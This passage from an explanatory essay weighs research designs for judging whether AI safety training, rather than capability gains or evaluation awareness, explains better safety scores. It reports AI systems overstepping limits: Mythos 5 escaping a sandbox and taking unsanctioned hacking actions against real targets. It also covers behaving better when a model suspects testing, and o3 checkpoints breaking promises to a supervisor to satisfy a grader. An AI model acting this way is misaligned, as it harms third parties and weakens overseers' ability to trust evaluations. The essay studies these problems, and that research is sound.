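Better training is a plausible explanation for the fall. According to 杨, Anthropic's researchers think that examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped, but they haven't fully established the cause. Capability could have contributed too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, judges Mythos 5.2 moderately more capable than Mythos 5, and a more capable agent may be better at working out what it is allowed to do, or at finishing the task without outside help. Mythos 5.2 does much better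 than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but the results don't show how often either would leave a sandbox in ordinary use, where temptations are rarer and other safeguards are in place.

The wording of the instructions also has a large effect. When they described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Clearer instructions in a new version of the test could therefore produce an apparent gain as large as the one between model generations.

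Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

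If Mythos 5 broke rules in the sandbox because it thought nothing there was real, its 39% overstates how often it would break them in a situation it took seriously. If Mythos 5.2 followed the rules because it thought someone was watching, its 3.1% is too low. Either error would exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

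Models' awareness of being tested may also become harder to measure. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so a fall in how often models mention being tested wouldn't prove that they had become less aware. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

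Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 had acted on such reasoning when its targets were real people. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.

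## Which designs can credit a gain to safety work?

Researchers can use detrending, cointegration tests, capability adjustment and paired generations to try to separate the causes of a higher safety score after the developer has changed them together. The causes are much easier to separate if a researcher changes one and keeps the others fixed.

We could mostly tell whether GPT-6 Astra's gain came from safety work if OpenAI had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra's new training against jailbreaks, and Astra without it. The table shows the share of cyber jailbreaks that each version refuses. Figures marked with an asterisk are invented.

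| Model | Without the new training | With the new training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 75%* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70%* | 91.5% |

The 32.5-point rise would then have three parts. The training adds 16 points to Sol, and the other changes between the models add 11 points without the training. The remaining 5.5 points are how much more the training adds to Astra than to Sol.

### Training the same model with and without a method

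In the most direct design, researchers make two copies of one base model, apply a safety method to only one copy, and test both for safety and capability. The copies have the same architecture and earlier training data, so these can't explain a difference between them. The design assumes that the copies differ only in the safety method, but they often differ in other ways too, such as when the method includes extra training or practice on material that resembles the test.

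Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Safety Mid-Training* at three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. Their method adds a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For each prompt in a large set, some harmful and some ordinary, the base model writes out the user's goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best response. It then trains on those texts, about 200 million tokens in all.

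Before any fine-tuning, the extra stage cut the average success rate of attacks by 72% to 81%. But it also nearly doubled the smallest model's average score on general benchmarks, from 29.8 to 58.6, so greater capability could explain part of the gain. A fairer comparison comes after fine-tuning, when both copies have learned to answer questions from the same source of examples, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are averages over three mixtures of fine-tuning data:

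| Parameters | Attack success without the stage | Attack success with it | General score without the stage | General score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 20.8% | 11.9% | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| 4 billion | 26.2% | 9.4% | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| 8 billion | 12.6% | 6.7% | 77.8 | 78.0 |

In the smallest and largest models, the general scores barely differ, yet attacks succeed only a little over half as often. Capability, at least as these benchmarks measure it, can't explain that difference, and neither can extra training alone. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the same amount of data without the harmful prompts, attack success stayed high. Training on only harmful prompts reduced it to zero, but the model also refused many more harmless requests.

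The gain doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger, though a range of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters provides little evidence about the largest commercial models. The gain also survived later training fairly well. When reinforcement learning used only general tasks instead of a mixture that included safety, the 4-billion-parameter model's final safety score was 13.2 points lower without the extra stage and 1.4 points lower with it.

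An experiment can also start earlier, in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. In the main test, an AI assistant must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers used scenarios from one set of questions to create the invented documents in the training data, and kept a second set out of that data.

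| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios used in training | Misaligned choices, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The gain extended to the new questions and remained after identical fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average capability fell by at most 4 points, so greater capability doesn't explain the safety gain.

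However, the new questions had the same format as the old ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the idea further from the training data, in a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of the aligned stories, a second on the same number of misaligned stories, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, with no safety training, and ended up with similar capability.

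On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies came out in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, both sets of stories led to scores at least as high as the third copy's, and the aligned stories had no consistent advantage over the misaligned ones. On tests of agents, the three averages didn't differ significantly. Without the misaligned copy, a reader might have credited the gains in chat to the good examples in the aligned stories. OpenAI suggests that merely drawing the model's attention to alignment may have been enough to produce those gains.

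Repeating an experiment at several model sizes shows whether a method still works on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with and without medical text. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to test. Filtering out medical text had a larger effect on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. On multiple-choice exams, it scored near chance in medicine, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

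That result is relevant to the WMDP tests of dangerous knowledge, on which more capable models did worse. Within this range of sizes, a developer could make models larger without giving them the unwanted knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for a model thousands of times larger, or for good conduct, which a developer can't produce just by removing text.

Developers can connect a small experiment to a real release by reporting both. OpenAI did so in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which introduces a method that trains models for safe answers instead of refusals. The paper compares two pairs of models. The first pair, similar to o4-mini, differed only in the type of safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, data and capability. The results were broadly similar in both pairs, which makes it more plausible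 that the method contributed to the difference between the released models but doesn't show how much.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Comparing checkpoints from one run removes differences between developers, architectures and starting points. If the run includes no safety training, safety work can't explain a change in the safety score between an early and a late checkpoint, so the comparison shows how capability training alone affects that score.

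*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four checkpoints from a run of this kind for OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

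To tell them apart, the researchers made the two goals conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

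| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same tendency appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, successive checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and over fictional European laws.

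When Højmark and colleagues set users, leadership and law against each other, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints are simply better at absorbing invented documents, although late checkpoints did mention the documents more often in their reasoning. The rise remained when the researchers kept only answers that recalled the documents correctly, but on ten of the tests this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

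The study therefore shows a safety property getting worse during capability training. The three OpenAI runs with aligned, misaligned and no stories also lacked safety training, yet scores on most of their chat tests, except blackmail, improved as reinforcement learning went on. The two results are compatible because a model that acts to get high marks from its graders may also score well on alignment tests once it can infer what those tests reward. Neither study tests whether this happened in the chat results.

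Capability, the length of the model's reasoning and its experience with graders all grow together during a training run. A checkpoint study, which assumes that only the amount of training changes, therefore has the trend problem on a smaller scale. The o3 results come from a single run and can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of more practice with graders. To credit a gain to safety training, a developer could save a checkpoint just before that stage and continue it in two branches, with equal amounts of training but safety data in only one.

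### Difference-in-differences across families

Outsiders can't train a company's model twice, but they may be able to compare a family that adopts a safety method with one that doesn't. Suppose the rates of unsafe behaviour are as follows:

| Family | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the method | 30% | 12% | −18 points |
| Doesn't adopt it | 28% | 22% | −6 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated effect of −18 − (−6) = −12 points. Measuring the change within each family removes lasting differences between the developers. Subtracting one family's change from the other's removes whatever affected both equally, such as an easier test or better public training data.

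The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which uses the design to study the coding tool Cursor, describes this as assuming that both groups would have followed similar paths, on average, without the treatment. In the example, this means assuming that the adopting family would also have improved by 6 points, to 24%, if it hadn't adopted the method.

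Unequal capability gains can easily violate this assumption. If the adopting family's new model gained 10 more capability points than the other family's, and each capability point reduces unsafe behaviour by half a point, then 5 of the 12 points come from capability. Timing can also mislead, since a developer may adopt a method because its last model did unusually badly. If bad luck accounted for 4 of the original 30 points, those 4 would probably have disappeared without the method.

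Even a change that reaches both families may not cancel out. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare how two architectures' grammar scores change when they train on images as well as text. The effect of the new training data cancels out only if it is the same for both architectures. Similarly, newer web text may improve one developer's models more than another's.

Earlier generations offer a partial check. If both families had also improved by 6 points in the previous generation, the assumption would be more believable, although two similar steps are weak evidence. The starting levels also matter. When the levels are close, as at 30% and 28%, assuming equal changes in points gives nearly the same result as assuming equal proportional changes. If the adopting family had started at 60%, a 6-point fall would have taken it to 54%, but a proportional fall would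 have taken it to about 47%.

With so few families, it is also hard to tell whether the estimate is just luck. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment that has no effect, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A common test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% with five. The fitted model matches a single treated unit exactly, so the test behaves as if that unit had no random variation.

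*Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) explains that one treated group gives only one estimate, which isn't enough to tell how much that estimate might have varied. Researchers have to estimate the variation from the untreated groups and assume that the treated group varies to a similar degree, which is a strong assumption when developers have very different habits.

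Across the nine upgrades that Li and colleagues tested on ODCV-Bench, changes in misconduct had a standard deviation of about 11 points, which gives a rough idea of the variation. If that is typical of upgrades without a new safety method, a comparison between two families has a standard error of 11 × √2, or about 16 points. The estimate of 12 points would then be well within ordinary variation. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 14 families on each side of the comparison.

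Developers may also adopt a method at different times, so a model family can serve as a comparison until it adopts the method itself. After that, the comparison can understate a later adopter's gain, because the early adopter continues to improve if the method's benefits keep growing.

No published study seems to have applied difference-in-differences to safety scores across model families, but the design does work within a training run. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it on checkpoints of Pythia, a set of open models, to measure how much training on a text helps a model predict it. They compared batches of text the model had already trained on with text it never saw. They knew exactly when the model trained on each batch, they had many texts, and the order of the training data was random. Comparisons between AI companies have none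 of these advantages.

### Interrupted time series

If every developer adopts a method at once, no untreated family remains for comparison. An interrupted time series uses the family's own past instead. The analyst fits

score = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the change + error

where "after" is 0 before the method arrives and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is a sudden jump and β₃ is a change in slope. The method gets credit for the jump and the new slope, on the assumption that the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed at the same moment.

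A new model generation nearly always violates that assumption, because size, data and safety training all change at once. The design works better for a deployed product, where a developer might add a filter without changing the model. Testing the product daily would also give hundreds of scores instead of ten.

A useful check is to rerun the analysis as if the change had happened earlier. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) looks for a change in scientific writing in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. False dates between 2018 and 2021 often produced changes in the same direction. The estimate for the word "across" in AI papers was 2.98 at the earliest false date, 4.80 at the latest and 6.10 at the real one. The real date gave the largest effect in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the style had clearly begun to change before ChatGPT.

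A similar study, *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025), found lasting changes in some features of headlines after the releases of several early models. One of these models, Gopher, apparently never had a public web interface, so news writers are unlikely to have used it much. An analyst who finds a jump in safety scores after a new safety method is introduced should therefore check how often jumps that large occur without one.

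### Tests that the method should not affect

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect, so any effect that appears points to a problem. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for epidemiologists. The treatment must not affect the control outcome, and the same sources of bias must affect both the control outcome and the outcome of interest.

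For a method that trains models to resist jailbreaks, the control might be a test of social bias. Suppose successful jailbreaks fall from 30% to 12%, but biased answers also fall from 25% to 20%. Something other than the method, such as greater capability or a more lenient grader, may have caused the fall in biased answers. If that also lowered the jailbreak rate by 5 points, the method accounts for the other 13 points of the 18-point drop.

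A suitable control is hard to find, because safety training often has wide effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that training for beneficial behaviour improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style and apparent personality, as *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out. If the jailbreak training itself reduced biased answers, subtracting those 5 points would understate its effect.

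A test that the method is unlikely to affect may also miss the biases it is meant to detect. Jailbreak training is unlikely to change scores on school arithmetic, but a more lenient safety grader won't change them either, so the arithmetic test can't reveal the grader's leniency. *Negative controls*, an article on the pitfalls of such tests, adds that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out and make a flawed comparison look sound.

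Some of the experiments above had good controls. Rathi and Radford tested subjects other than medicine, where performance would also have dropped if the filtering had made the models worse overall. The o3 study included conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which would have shown a similar rise if later checkpoints had become more responsive to every invented belief. Both controls worked because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

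### What outsiders can do

Developers often don't disclose when they added a safety method to training or how the model would have scored without it. Outsiders can still run experiments on open models. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for each pretraining run, but they have published the models, so others can run new safety tests on them without repeating the training. Adding a shorter training stage to an existing base model, as Zhao and colleagues did, takes much less computing.

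Outsiders can also compare a safety-trained model with a counterpart that lacks the training, where one exists. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses such pairs to measure how much safety training reduces usefulness in different languages. The counterpart shows how well the model handled each language before safety training, so existing weakness in a language isn't blamed on the training. The same pairs could show how much of a model's safety score predates the safety training.

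For closed models, outsiders can ask the same questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found shifts on September 3, September 24 and October 2, 2024. The last matched a known update to GPT-4o and appeared only in that model's answers. The study could not determine precisely what caused the other two.

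More recent tracking has the same difficulty. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5. Answers from Mistral's chatbot changed mid-month, at the same time as its interface. Neither result concerns safety, but daily safety tests could detect changes in the same way. But without a record from the developer, an outsider can't tell whether a change came from a new model, a new filter or a new hidden instruction.

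The most valuable disclosure would be an ablation, a test of the same model without one part of its training. For every major safety method, a developer could publish safety and capability scores for matched versions with and without it, at more than one size. The developer could avoid releasing the less safe version, which might be dangerous, by publishing only the scores or letting an outside group run the tests under supervision. Researchers from Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, worked with OpenAI on the o3 study, which shows that such access is possible.

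Dates would be easier for developers to share. A difference-in-differences study requires knowing which model generation first used a method, and a release date is a poor substitute. If a method entered training one generation earlier than outsiders think, their "before" model was already trained with it, and they may find no effect even if the method works well. An interrupted time series requires a dated log of every change to a deployed product, including filters and hidden instructions.

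Developers could also publish capability scores from just before safety training, which researchers need to adjust for capability. If developers kept old models available under fixed version names, outsiders could run new tests on old and new models on the same day, with the same grader.

| Design | What it rules out | What it needs | Carried out for language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired generations | lasting differences between developers | old and new models on the same test | yes, often |
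| Adjusting for capability | differences in measured capability | an accurate score from before safety training | yes, but with imperfect scores |
| Detrending | a shared steady trend | many models and a suitable scale | for capability scores, apparently not for safety |
| Cointegration test | two series that drift apart for good | dozens of generations at least | apparently not |
| Same model with and without a method | nearly everything except the method and what comes with it | control over training, and a well-chosen comparison copy | yes, by Zhao and colleagues, Tice and colleagues and OpenAI |
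| The same experiment at several sizes | a gain that larger models outgrow, within the sizes tested | several pairs of training runs | yes, in small models, by Zhao and colleagues and Rathi and Radford |
| Checkpoints of one run | differences between runs, and safety training if the run had none | saved checkpoints | yes, by Højmark and colleagues, for one run |
| Difference-in-differences across families | lasting differences, and changes that affect all families equally | adoption dates, parallel trends and many families | apparently not for safety; Lesci and colleagues used it within training runs to study memorisation |
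| Interrupted time series | a steady trend that began before the method | frequent scores and exact dates of changes | apparently not for safety, though outsiders track chatbots' political answers |
| Negative controls | causes that affect every test equally | a test with the same biases that the method can't affect | in part, by Højmark and colleagues and Rathi and Radford |
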